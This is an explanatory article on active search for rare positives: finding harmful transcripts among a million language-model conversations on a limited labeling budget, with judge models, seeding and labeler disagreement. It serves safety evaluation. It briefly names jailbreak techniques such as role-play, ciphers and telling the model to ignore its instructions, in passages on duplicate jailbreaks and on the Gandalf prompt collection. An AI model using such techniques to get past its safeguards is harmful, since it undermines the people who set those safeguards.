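# Active search for rare positives in large unlabeled pools

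## What it means to search for rare positives

Active search means finding as many members of a rare class as possible in a large collection when checking each item takes time or money. The searcher checks a few items and uses the results to choose the next ones, until the time or money runs out. In a related task, rare category detection, the goal is to find at least one example of every rare class, including classes that nobody has named yet.

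Much of the early motivation came from drug discovery. A laboratory can hold far more compounds than it can afford to test, and only a few of them will be useful. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, take this kind of screening as their main case. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, add fraud detection and product recommendation. Lawyers have the same problem when they must find the documents relevant to a lawsuit in a large archive. They use technology-assisted review, in which a classifier learns from reviewers' decisions and ranks the remaining documents. Medical researchers writing systematic reviews also face this problem, because they must screen thousands of abstracts to find the handful of studies that qualify.

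### A million transcripts

Suppose a company has one million transcripts of conversations between users and a language model, and it wants to find the ones in which the model produced something harmful. The transcripts are the *pool*, the fixed collection of unlabeled items to search, and each harmful transcript is a *positive*. The pool contains 500 positives, but the searcher does not know this number. The *prevalence*, the share of the pool that is positive, is therefore 0.05 percent, or one transcript in 2,000. Only an expert reader can determine whether a transcript is harmful, and the company can pay for 5,000 readings. This *label budget* covers 0.5 percent of the pool.

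Both the size and the rarity in the example are plausible. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) draws on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of one million conversations from two websites where people tried out and compared models in 2023. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01 percent of ChatGPT messages indicate a mental health problem such as psychosis or mania, according to the heise news article *ChatGPT*. That figure concerns signs of distress, not harmful outputs, but it is a fifth of the prevalence in the example.

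Suppose the company uses all 5,000 labels and finds 400 harmful transcripts. Its *recall*, the share of all positives in the pool that it has found, is 400 out of 500, or 80 percent. Its *precision*, the share of the selected items that are positive, is 400 out of 5,000, or 8 percent. The highest possible precision for a search that uses all 5,000 labels is 10 percent, because the pool holds only 500 positives. The company can calculate precision from its own records, but not recall, because it doesn't know how many positives the pool holds.

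Accuracy is not a useful measure at this prevalence, because a classifier that labels every transcript harmless is right 99.95 percent of the time without finding any harmful ones.

### Why random labeling fails

The obvious baseline is to draw 5,000 transcripts at random and read them. Each has a 0.0005 chance of being harmful, so the expected haul is 5,000 × 0.0005 = 2.5 positives. The chance of drawing none at all is very nearly

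(1 − 0.0005)^5,000 ≈ e^(−2.5) ≈ 0.08,

or about 8 percent. Slightly more than half the time the experts will see two harmful transcripts or fewer, and only about one time in 25 will they see more than five.

Adding more random labels helps only slowly. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one harmful transcript, the company would need about 6,000 random labels, a thousand more than it has. To find half of the harmful transcripts on average, it would need 500,000, because the expected recall of random labeling equals the fraction of the pool that the experts read. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) treats 1 percent prevalence as already too rare for random labeling at reasonable cost, since 1,000 labels yield around ten positives. Positives are twenty times rarer in the transcript pool, so 1,000 labels there yield half a positive on average.

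Random sampling is a very bad way to find rare positives, but unlike any cleverer selection method, it is not biased toward any part of the class. This makes random samples valuable for estimating what a search has missed.

### Learning a class and collecting it

*Active learning* is a standard machine learning method for getting the most out of few labels. A classifier trains on the labels collected so far and assigns every unlabeled item a probability of being positive. A selection rule uses those probabilities to pick the next batch, an annotator labels it, and the classifier trains again on the larger set. This repeats until the labeling budget runs out, and the final output is the trained classifier.

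The best-known selection rule is *uncertainty sampling*, which picks the item whose probability of being positive is closest to one half. It chooses the x that minimizes |Pr(y = 1 | x, D) − 1/2|, where y = 1 means positive and D is the set of labels so far. The reasoning is that a label the classifier could already predict will barely change it, while a label on a borderline item will move the boundary between the classes.

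Active search keeps the same loop but changes the objective. Garnett and colleagues score a finished search by u(D) = Σ yᵢ, the number of positives among the labeled items. An accurate classifier improves this score only if it leads to more positives. They point out that a search could score very well and still leave behind a model that is wrong about large parts of the pool. This is acceptable if the goal is to find fraudsters rather than to understand fraud.

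The simplest rule for the new objective, called the *greedy policy*, is to label the item most likely to be positive. If the classifier gives three transcripts probabilities of 0.93, 0.52 and 0.04, uncertainty sampling sends the expert the transcript at 0.52, while the greedy policy sends the one at 0.93. If the probabilities are calibrated, the expected number of positives from this label is 0.93 under the greedy policy and 0.52 under uncertainty sampling.

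In principle, finding a positive can take far fewer labels than learning to predict every item's label. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) constructs a case with one very common item that is sure to be positive and a long list of other items, each positive or negative by an independent coin flip. A searcher needs only one label, for the common item. A learner has to predict every coin flip and can do no better than chance on those it has not seen, so the number of labels it needs grows in proportion to the length of the list. Because positives are common in this construction, it shows that such a gap is possible but not how much the choice of objective matters on real data.

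Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020) compare the two rules directly in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*. The paper is mainly about speeding up selection in enormous pools, but the comparison comes from its baseline runs, which score every item in the pool. The researchers took ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and used half of the classes to train a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. The images in the other half, 639,906 in all, became the pool. They ran searches for 450 classes, each making up between 0.114 and 0.203 percent of the pool. Each search began with five positive images and 95 random negatives. It then trained a simple classifier (logistic regression), picked 100 more images to label, and repeated the process until it had 2,000 labels.

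The greedy policy found 74.5 percent of the positives on average and uncertainty sampling found 57.2 percent. An average class has about 1,280 images, so the greedy policy found roughly 220 more per class with the same number of labels. The two policies produced almost equally good classifiers. Coleman and colleagues measured them by mean average precision, which is 1 when a classifier ranks every positive in a separate test set above every negative. The greedy runs scored 0.693 and the uncertainty runs 0.695, compared with 0.436 for random labeling.

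The near-tie in classifier quality is probably due largely to a ceiling, so it doesn't show that the greedy policy can collect far more positives without giving anything up. A classifier trained on every label in the pool scored only 0.699, so by 2,000 labels neither rule had much left to gain. Coleman and colleagues observe that most of these classes form tight clusters, which a classifier can learn from few examples.

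With fewer labels, the greedy policy does produce a worse classifier. Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026), in *Positive-First Most Ambiguous*, started from one positive and five negative images and allowed only 250 further labels, ten at a time. On a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, the greedy policy's classifier reached an F1 score (a single number that combines precision and recall) of 0.630, and the uncertainty rule's reached 0.735. The most likely positives tend to resemble the positives already found, so the classifier learns little from them. This matters to a collector too, because the classifier also determines what to label next. Garnett and colleagues use Bayesian decision theory to derive an answer, exact in principle, to how much of the labeling budget should go toward improving the classifier.

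The advantage in recall is not universal either. Coleman and colleagues repeated the comparison on OpenImages, a pool of 6.8 million photographs, using 153 classes that each made up 0.002 to 0.088 percent of the pool. After 2,000 labels, both rules had found about 35 percent of the positives. Noisy labels may be one reason, because people had verified only some of the images for each class and the experiment counted the rest as negative.

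Zaher and colleagues define the greedy score as f(x), the classifier's probability that item x is positive, and the uncertainty score as 1 − |0.5 − f(x)|. When f(x) is below 0.5, the uncertainty score equals 0.5 + f(x), which ranks items in the same order as f(x). The two rules therefore pick the same items as long as no unlabeled item has f(x) above 0.5. When positives are rare and hard to recognize, a search may spend much of its budget while this is true.

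This matters for the transcripts because their prevalence of 0.05 percent falls within the OpenImages range and well below the ImageNet range. The company should choose the greedy policy over uncertainty sampling if it wants to find harmful transcripts rather than train a classifier, but it should not count on a gain of 17 percentage points. The comparison is still relevant, since *FunnelAL* (2026), a method for finding a single class in a large pool, uses both rules as points of reference.

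### Three different goals

Finding many positives is also only one of the goals a searcher might have. Suppose 460 of the 500 harmful transcripts show the model helping with fraud, and the other 40 are split evenly among four other kinds of harm. A search that returns 450 fraud transcripts has a recall of 90 percent but misses four of the five kinds of harm. Engineers who want to know the ways their model fails would be better off with five transcripts, one of each kind, even though recall would be only 1 percent. Their search has to move on once it finds an example of one kind, whereas an active search would keep collecting similar ones. It also has to look for positives unlike any it has already found. Garnett and colleagues therefore treat the discovery of unseen classes as a separate problem from their own.

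A lawyer who must hand over the relevant documents, or a company that must tell a regulator how many harmful transcripts there were, also needs evidence that the search has found most of the positives. Silcock and Löwe describe the aim of technology-assisted review as ranking documents until reviewers have found most of the relevant ones. Suppose the company has found 475 harmful transcripts, which is 95 percent of the total. The remaining 25 are among 995,000 transcripts that no expert has read, or about one in 40,000. The company can see only that new positives have stopped turning up. That could mean that few are left, or that the classifier does not recognize the remaining ones.

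Telling these apart requires labels collected for measurement. Garnett and colleagues call a closely related task *active surveying*, in which the searcher picks items to estimate the size of a class rather than to find its members. Labels for measurement come out of the same budget as labels for search. If the company spent 1,000 of its 5,000 labels on a random sample, it would expect to find at most half a harmful transcript in that sample, on average.

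The table lists each goal with the procedure that serves it. A *stopping rule* determines when to end the search. A *recall certificate* is a statistical statement, with a stated confidence, that recall is at least a given level.

| Goal | What counts as success | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| As many positives as possible within the budget | The number of positives among the 5,000 labels | Active search |
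| One example of every kind | The number of kinds with at least one labeled example | Rare category detection |
| Nearly all positives, with proof | High recall that the searcher can demonstrate | Technology-assisted review with a stopping rule and a recall certificate |

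## Defining a positive and deciding who labels

These procedures all need someone to decide whether a transcript is a positive, and "harmful" is too vague a criterion for that. A model might explain how a poison works inside a murder mystery, or answer a user in crisis correctly but coldly. Two experts could reasonably disagree about either. If the company settles such cases halfway through the search, its early and late labels will follow different definitions of a positive, and the classifier will train on both.

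Borderline cases make up a larger share of search results than of a random sample, because they score almost as high as real positives. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day and had three people label each one. Their guidelines separated hateful tweets, which attack people over a characteristic such as religion or gender, from merely offensive ones. On average, 0.7 percent were hateful, and offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common, depending on the language. When a detection model ranked the 20,000 tweets from each language or country by how hateful they seemed, about a third of the top 50 were merely offensive.

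A written definition should therefore describe the near misses as well as the positives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the Claude assistant for signs that it could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. They defined four levels of severity with examples, such as failing to correct a mistaken statistic (mild) and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot (severe). They found severe distortion of beliefs in 0.076 percent of conversations, close to the prevalence in the transcript pool.

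A graded scale also lets the searcher move the cutoff later without collecting new labels. But it can make a labeler look more accurate than it is. Sharma and colleagues report that their classifier came within one level of the human rating more than 95 percent of the time. Severe and moderate are one level apart, so a classifier could match that figure while rating many severe cases as moderate.

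### What counts as one item

Prevalence depends on the unit that the experts label. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01 percent of messages but 0.07 percent of weekly users.

Single messages are quick to read, but they lack context. Tonneau and colleagues found that some high-scoring tweets, usually replies, might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without the rest of the exchange. OpenAI likewise notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation. Prompts alone don't show whether the model complied, so for harmful outputs the transcript is the safer unit, and the expert can mark the passage that made it positive. Even a transcript can be too small if the harm builds up over several conversations.

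Near-duplicates can also inflate the count of positives. Suppose 100 of the 500 harmful transcripts come from one jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards) that users copied from a forum. Once an expert labels one of them, the greedy policy will probably pick the other 99, which adds 99 positives to the count but teaches the company almost nothing. It is better to merge such copies into one item before the search and record how many there were. Tonneau and colleagues similarly dropped retweets before sampling, to focus on original posts. The check for duplicates should compare the model's responses as well as the prompts, because the same jailbreak can produce a refusal in one transcript and harmful instructions in another.

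### When experts disagree

Researchers often measure agreement between two labelers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, two labelers agreed on 85.8 percent of 1,440 responses when choosing between two classes, a kappa of 0.71. With three classes, agreement fell to 78.1 percent and kappa to 0.60. Agreement was much lower for the subtler harms in *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people. Kappa for harmful versus safe responses averaged 0.31, and it was only 0.09 for responses that express pity.

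Professional training does not remove disagreement between labelers. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 model responses to mental health prompts on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor reliability. Responses about psychosis and suicide were among the most disputed.

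Some of the low agreement may come from the responses being alike, since the measure falls when there is little difference to detect. But that can't explain the low agreement on boundaries and disclaimers. One psychiatrist gave 92 percent of the responses a 2 because they did not remind the user that they came from an AI. Another thought it was enough to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy, and gave scores of 3 to 5. If a score of 2 made a response a positive, the first psychiatrist would label 332 responses positive and the second hardly any. Averaging their scores gives a standard that neither holds, so the company has to choose one standard and write it down.

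A written standard seems to help. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement among people who used criteria developed with clinicians to rate responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. The project left using domain experts as raters to future work. The result suggests that people can apply a rule consistently, as a search requires, but not that other psychiatrists would accept the rule.

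*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, gives a workable procedure for the remaining disputes. Two experts labeled each output without seeing each other's labels or any automated score, and could flag a case as ambiguous. The researchers calculated agreement from these labels before a third expert settled the disputes.

Reading every transcript twice would limit the company to 2,500 transcripts on its budget of 5,000 labels. It could instead give a second reading only to transcripts that the first expert calls positive. If 8 percent of first readings come back positive, the budget covers about 4,630 first readings and 370 second ones. This corrects false positives but misses positives that the first expert wrongly dismissed, so some of the second readings should go to high-scoring transcripts that received a negative label.

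### What a judge model does at low prevalence

A *judge model*, an automatic classifier or language model that labels items in place of a person, can read the whole pool. Its *sensitivity* s is the share of positives that it flags, and its *specificity* c is the share of negatives that it leaves alone. At prevalence p, the precision of the flagged set is

s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)).

Suppose the judge has 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity. It flags 450 of the 500 harmful transcripts and 9,995 of the 999,500 harmless ones. Precision is 450 / 10,445, or 4.3 percent, and the flagged set is about twice the label budget. If the experts read 5,000 flagged transcripts at random, they can expect to find about 215 positives, compared with 2.5 from the unfiltered pool, but recall is only 43 percent. For the flagged set to fit the budget at the same sensitivity, specificity would have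 to exceed 99.5 percent.

If only flagged items go to review, the experts never see the other 50 harmful transcripts. Spot checks will not reveal them either, because they are among 989,555 unflagged transcripts, and the experts would have to read nearly 20,000 of those to expect to find one.

Several published judges do worse than the one in the example. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for audio language models, compared a judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge caught 183 of 186 unsafe responses but also flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, often because of their topic. Its precision in that sample was 81 percent. At the same error rates, it would flag about 137,000 items in the transcript pool, and only one in 280 would be harmful. Its precision in the pool could be much better than that, because ordinary traffic is probably easier to judge than responses to harmful requests,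 but precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision in a pool like this one.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested four judges on 596 responses. A dedicated safety classifier caught 97.4 percent of the harmful ones, but its reported scores imply that it also flagged around 16 percent of the harmless ones. A general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, flagged only about 1 percent of the harmless responses but caught only 17.4 percent of the harmful ones. At that rate, it would find 87 of the 500 positives in the transcript pool. All four judges are small by current standards, and larger ones may well do better.

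Tonneau and colleagues measured how well models detect hate speech at its real prevalence. Average precision, which is 100 percent for a perfect ranking, was 40 percent on existing academic hate speech datasets and 9.4 percent on their random tweets. Some of that drop probably occurred because positives are rarer in the random tweets, which lowers precision even when error rates stay the same. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

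Judges also make different kinds of mistakes, and the kind matters more to a search than the overall error rate. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked judges to compare the same pairs of answers repeatedly and found that the verdict flipped 13.6 percent of the time on average. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments reduces this random error, but not the errors a judge makes consistently. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, one of the judges, Fanar, missed violations 14 to 20 times as often as it raised false alarms when its prompt contained no examples. Its safety filter also stopped it from judging many of the bad cases. A search for harmful transcripts should send items blocked this way to an expert. The company also can't rely on a judge's published scores, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's outputs can do worse on another's.

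### Combining cheap and expensive labels

The most common arrangement is to filter and then confirm. Sharma and colleagues used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations and a stronger one to grade the rest. Their filter kept almost 90 percent of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating, and the second model could not recover the others. The filter also discarded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. This suited their definition, but a company searching for cases where a model gave harmful help would lose many of its positives.

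A looser filter misses fewer harmful transcripts. Suppose that lowering the judge's threshold raises sensitivity to 98 percent and reduces specificity to 95 percent. The judge then flags about 50,500 transcripts, 490 of them harmful. That is far too many to read, but the flagged set is a good pool for active search because its prevalence is nearly 1 percent instead of 0.05 percent.

Alternatively, the judge's score can be one input to the classifier that ranks the pool. Any transcript can then still be found, and the classifier can learn from the expert labels how much weight to give the score. But a positive that the judge missed still starts far down the ranking. With the original judge, a flagged transcript has a 4.3 percent chance of being harmful and an unflagged one about 0.005 percent, some 850 times less. The classifier's other inputs have to make up that difference for a missed positive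 to rank high.

Evaluators can also combine judge and expert labels to estimate how common failures are. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a small expert-labeled sample to correct a large judge-labeled one for the judge's error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same two kinds of labels to test whether a model's rate of unsafe responses exceeds a limit. At very low prevalence, such a correction is sensitive to small mistakes in the estimated error rates. If the company estimated its judge's false positive rate at 0.9 percent when the true rate was 1 percent, it would infer about 1,600 harmful transcripts instead of the actual 500.

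### Multifidelity active search

If noisy labels also use up the budget, the searcher has to decide which items to send to which labeler. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (Nguyen, Modiri and Garnett, 2021) studies this problem with one exact labeler and one noisy labeler working in parallel. The noisy labeler returns k labels in the time the exact one takes to return one. With 300 exact labels and k = 5, the search can use 1,495 noisy labels. Only positives that the exact labeler confirms count toward the score.

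The search estimates an item's probability from the labels of similar items. It also uses noisy labels, including the item's own, but gives them less weight and re-estimates that weight at every step. When a labeler becomes free, the policy, MF-ENS, scores each candidate item as follows.

1. It supposes that the labeler answers "positive", then that it answers "negative", and updates all the other probabilities for each answer.
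2. It assumes that the search will then spend all its remaining exact labels at once, on the items most likely to be positive. The expected haul is the sum of their probabilities. Call the lowest probability in this batch p\*.
3. Before that final batch, it allows a few more noisy labels. These go to the items outside the batch with the highest value of E[max(Pr(positive | noisy label) − p\*, 0)], the expected gain from swapping the item into the batch.
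4. It goes through every combination of answers to those noisy questions, rebuilds the final batch for each, and averages the hauls according to how likely the answers are.
5. It averages again over the two answers in step 1. If the exact labeler is the free one, it adds the item's own probability of being positive. The item with the highest total goes to the labeler.

As an example of step 3, suppose p\* is 0.30 and an item outside the batch has a probability of 0.20. The noisy labeler has a 25 percent chance of calling it positive, which would raise its probability to 0.60. A noisy label is then worth 0.25 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.075 expected positives. If even a positive answer would leave the item below 0.30, the label is worth nothing.

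Nguyen and colleagues tested the policy on two encodings of a drug discovery problem, where about 0.5 percent of compounds were positive, and on a collection of alloys in which 4 percent were positive. Each search started from one known positive. They simulated the noisy labeler by flipping 10 or 30 percent of the positives to negative and the same number of negatives to positive. The table gives the average number of positives found with 300 exact labels. The simple rule sends the most uncertain items to the noisy labeler and the most likely positives to the exact one.

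| Collection | Positives flipped | Noisy labels per exact label | Exact labels only | Simple rule | MF-ENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, first encoding | 10% | 5 | 218 | 237 | 250 |
| Drugs, first encoding | 30% | 2 | 213 | 207 | 226 |
| Drugs, second encoding | 10% | 5 | 197 | 211 | 243 |
| Drugs, second encoding | 30% | 2 | 186 | 191 | 208 |
| Alloys | 10% | 5 | 279 | 287 | 294 |
| Alloys | 30% | 2 | 278 | 278 | 286 |

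MF-ENS found more positives than the other two methods in every row. With the noisier labels, the simple rule once did worse than ignoring the noisy labeler. Planning future questions to the noisy labeler in steps 3 and 4 contributed little, since the full policy averaged 237 positives across all the experiments and a version without this planning averaged 235.

These gains may not carry over to a judge model. The simulated noisy labels had a precision of 70 to 90 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for the judge in the transcript pool. A judge with 90 percent precision would raise about 50 false alarms in that pool instead of 9,995. And if the judge is cheap enough to run on all million transcripts, the company doesn't need to choose which ones it labels. The method is better suited to labelers of intermediate cost, such as trained reviewers who are not experts.

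### How a consistent error steers the search

The simulated errors also fell at random, and random errors disrupt the search less than systematic ones. If a transcript has ten labeled neighbors, all truly harmful, and the labeler misses a random 10 percent of positives, about nine of the ten labels are still correct and the transcript keeps a high score. But if the labeler always labels harmful instructions inside a story as harmless, and all ten neighbors are of that kind, then all ten labels are negative. The transcript and others like it drop in the ranking, and the search moves elsewhere, so it collects few labels that could correct the mistake.

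Consistent false alarms are less dangerous as long as experts decide the final labels. If a judge flags every conversation about self-harm, the search will start with those conversations, the experts will label most of them negative, and the scores will fall. The search wastes labels but corrects the error. If the judge's labels go into the training data unchecked, each false alarm raises the scores of its neighbors, and the search keeps returning to the same harmless transcripts.

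Human labelers can cause the same problem. If the strict psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues labeled one part of the pool and the lenient one labeled another, the classifier would learn which part each had labeled as well as which responses were bad. Assigning transcripts to experts at random prevents this. A blind spot that all the experts share is harder to detect. The company's best chance of finding one is to have someone with a different standard, or a judge built on a different model, review the high-scoring transcripts that the experts rejected.

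## Finding the first positives

The greedy policy cannot rank the pool until a classifier has at least one positive to learn from. A *seed* is a labeled positive, or a written stand-in for one, that starts a search. Many published experiments assume that the searcher already has seeds. For example, Coleman and colleagues gave each search five.

In the transcript pool, the company would need about 2,000 random labels on average to find one seed, and it would have a 37 percent chance of finding none in its first 2,000. Finding five seeds would take about 10,000 labels on average, twice its budget of 5,000. If it spent the whole budget this way, it would have only an 11 percent chance of finding five or more. For a rarer kind of harm that appears in only ten transcripts in the pool, finding one would take about 91,000 random labels on average.

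The search can need far fewer labels once it has a seed. Suppose the million transcripts lay in a line and the 500 harmful ones were all next to each other. Without a seed, the company might have to label every 500th transcript, or 2,000 in all, to be sure of hitting the harmful stretch. With a seed, it could find each end of the stretch by repeatedly halving the remaining range, which takes about 20 labels per end. Real pools are not this orderly, but *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) shows that letting a person search for examples can exponentially reduce the number of labels needed in some problems.

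### Starting from one positive

A classifier also needs negatives, but these are easy to get when positives are rare. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, start with one relevant document, draw 100 others at random, and treat those as irrelevant without reading them. In the transcript pool, 100 random transcripts have a 95 percent chance of containing no harmful ones. The method draws a new 100 each time the classifier trains, so a mislabeled positive is unlikely to do lasting damage.

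Cormack and Grossman compared three kinds of seed: a random relevant document, the top relevant result of a keyword search, and the written description of what the lawyers wanted, used as if it were a document. The table shows how many documents a reviewer had to read to reach 75 percent recall on four topics from a legal search exercise.

| Topic | Random relevant document | Top keyword result | Written description |
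|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,200 |
| Compliance with an accounting standard | 8,000 | 8,300 | 8,300 |
| Financial forecasts | 4,300 | 3,800 | 4,100 |
| Football and gambling on it | 8,000 | 8,200 | 8,000 |

None of the three kinds of seed was consistently best. They also performed equally well on average across 103 subjects in a collection of about 800,000 news stories. In further runs, chance affected the results much more than the kind of seed did.

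The counts leave out the effort of finding the seed. A written description requires no searching, but finding a random positive in a pool like the company's takes enormous effort. A few searches on other collections failed, finding almost nothing beyond the seed. Cormack and Grossman say such failures are easy to notice and recommend starting again with another seed or another method.

### Where to get seeds

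The company already has a written description of a positive, because its experts needed one to label consistently. Using it to find the first positives may work less well here than in a legal archive, because a description of fraud will share many words with transcripts in which the model refuses to help with fraud, or in which a user asks how to avoid it. Writing the description as a short transcript in which the model complies would probably work better.

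Keyword searches are quick and work best when positives have a recognizable form. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn et al., 2025) collected 279,675 prompts from an online game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. To remove personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers, before publishing the prompts, the researchers ran an automatic detector, which flagged around 700 of them. A language model narrowed these to 78, and the researchers found 33 real cases among them by hand. That is about one in 8,500 prompts, so positives were even rarer than in the transcript pool. But the 33 are only the cases the detector could recognize, and nobody knows how many it missed.

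Harmful advice has no such fixed form, and even sensible queries can fail. In *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked five data scientists for queries that would find reviews of films and television shows. "Cinema" and "Rotten tomatoes" returned none. This is a minor problem for seeding, because the searcher can try another query. It is more serious to mistake a successful query for a complete search. Cormack and Grossman recount an experiment by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals refined keyword queries until they believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant documents. About 80 percent of the documents they retrieved were relevant and would have made excellent seeds, but these were only about 20 percent of all the relevant documents.

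An embedding query can find positives that use different words from the query. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The searcher embeds a description or a known positive and reads the transcripts with the closest lists. If 5 percent of those transcripts are harmful, the company must read about 20 to find each seed, instead of 2,000. But the closest transcripts may share the query's topic or style rather than the harm.

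Past incidents are real positives and take almost no effort to collect. *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (Attenberg and Provost, 2009) describes an advertiser who complained about the web pages where her ad had appeared. Those pages then became training data for a classifier of objectionable content. The company could use complaints and earlier investigations in the same way. But people mostly report harm that bothers them, and a user who wanted help with fraud and got it has no reason to complain.

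Experts can also write examples. This is the most direct way to cover a kind of harm that the company fears but has never seen, though the experts' idea of a harmful conversation may differ from what users write. The prompts collected by Pfister and colleagues partly address this problem, because more than 15,000 players wrote them while trying to defeat real defenses. They show how people get around safeguards, but the players were after a password, so one can learn little from the prompts about which harmful requests users make.

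A language model can generate hundreds of examples in minutes and vary their topic, tone and length. But it may refuse to write the most harmful ones, and its examples can be more alike than they seem. Pfister and colleagues note that automatic methods often produce less diverse attacks than people do. A classifier could also learn to recognize the model's writing style instead of the harm. An expert should therefore check the generated examples, and the company should replace them with real positives as soon as it finds some.

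Composed and generated examples are not in the pool, so they do not count as positives found. They are worth making only if they lead to positive transcripts in the pool.

### Searching compared with selective labeling

Attenberg and Provost tested whether people should search for examples or label the ones an algorithm selects, first in a working paper and then in *Why label when you can search?* (2010). Both researchers worked at AdSafe Media, a company that rated web pages for advertisers and already used these methods. Some of the content it looked for appeared on only one page in 10,000 to 10 million.

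One study compared four ways to choose which examples to label, using six text collections with 20 to 200 negatives for every positive. The methods were random labeling, uncertainty sampling, voting among several classifiers, and directed search, which supplied equal numbers of positives and negatives. The study measured the resulting classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive above a random negative. Directed search produced much better classifiers than the other methods.

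The gap widened as positives became rarer. Attenberg and Provost removed positives from one collection until there were 10,000 negatives for each remaining positive, which made positives five times rarer than the harmful transcripts. Random labeling and uncertainty sampling then could not reliably find a single positive in 10,000 labels.

The experiment simulated a searcher by drawing random positives from the labeled data, so it does not prove that people can search this well. A real searcher might find clearer examples or keep finding the same obvious kind. The study also measured classifier quality, not the number of positives found, and did not include the greedy policy.

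Levonian and colleagues addressed part of the first problem by using the data scientists' queries. They simulated a person who labeled 200 product reviews from a pool of 10,000 and used search only until two positives had turned up. For the rarest class, film and television reviews, search raised the F1 score from 0.667 to 0.718 with uncertainty sampling and from 0.258 to 0.345 with random labeling. The real queries worked at least as well as an idealized search like the one Attenberg and Provost had simulated. Search made almost no difference for the three more common classes. But even the rarest class made up 6.45 percent of the pool, which made it 129 times as common as the harmful transcripts. Search should help more in the transcript pool, provided that the queries still find positives.

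### When to stop searching for seeds

If a share q of labels comes back positive, finding one positive by labeling takes 1/q labels on average. Searching is more efficient as long as it finds a positive with less effort than labeling 1/q items.

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2018), in *Active Learning with Unbalanced Classes & Example-Generation Queries*, paid online workers $0.15 to find a news headline on a given topic and assumed $0.03 for labeling one, so a found headline cost as much as five labels. In the transcript pool, finding a positive by random labeling would take about 2,000 labels, which at $0.03 each would cost $60, or 400 times the price of a found headline. Finding a transcript would cost more than finding a headline, but search would still be cheaper than random labeling at any price below that of 2,000 labels. At the headline price, labeling the classifier's selections becomes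 cheaper than search once more than 20 percent of them are positive.

Attenberg and Provost compared classifier quality per unit of cost instead. On one collection, search and uncertainty sampling broke even when finding an example cost about eight times as much as labeling one. In practice, they could find several hundred positive web pages, each for about twice the cost of labeling a page. At the break-even price, searching first and switching to uncertainty sampling when the classifier stopped improving quickly produced a better classifier for the money than either method alone.

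The best time to switch between search and labeling is hard to predict, so Lin and colleagues use an algorithm that chooses between them repeatedly. It keeps estimating the cost of finding a positive by each method and picks the cheaper one, with a bonus for the method it has tried less. When there were 999 negatives for every positive, it began by labeling, found very few positives, and switched to search. It returned to labeling once the examples from search had improved the classifier. Across several topics and levels of rarity, it outscored the one-time switch by an average of 14.3 points on a measure that combines F1 scores over the whole budget. Search alone did well only when positives were very rare.

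They also tried labeling the items the classifier predicted to be positive, which is close to the greedy policy. To their surprise, uncertainty sampling found more positives until the budget was nearly gone, probably because the early classifier was too inaccurate for its positive predictions to be reliable. This is a reason not to rely heavily on the greedy policy after only one or two seeds.

### Seeding several categories at once

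Training a classifier for each kind of positive requires seeds of every kind. Suppose a team wanted to sort the Gandalf prompts by technique, such as role-play, ciphers, or telling the model to ignore its instructions. It could start by labeling a random sample, which would contain many examples of the common techniques and show how common each technique is. For the rarest techniques, it could embed one or two known examples and label their nearest neighbors. It could then train a classifier for each technique and label another 100 to 200 prompts near each classifier's decision boundary, where the classifier is least certain.

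Boundary labeling improves the classifiers but is a poor way to collect positives, because only about half of the prompts at the boundary are likely to be positive. For the transcripts, boundary labeling for five kinds of harm would take 500 to 1,000 labels, or 10 to 20 percent of the budget. The company should use that many labels only if it needs the classifiers afterward or expects them to help find many more harmful transcripts.

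### Why unlike seeds are better

A classifier trained on a few seeds cannot separate the features that make them positive from the other features they share. If all five of the company's seeds come from the same jailbreak and contain instructions for fraud, the classifier will give weight to the jailbreak's wording as well as to the fraud. It may then rank a refusal of the same jailbreak above a harmful transcript that starts with a plain request. If the seeds use different wordings, the harmful instructions are the main thing they share, and the classifier is more likely to learn to detect those.

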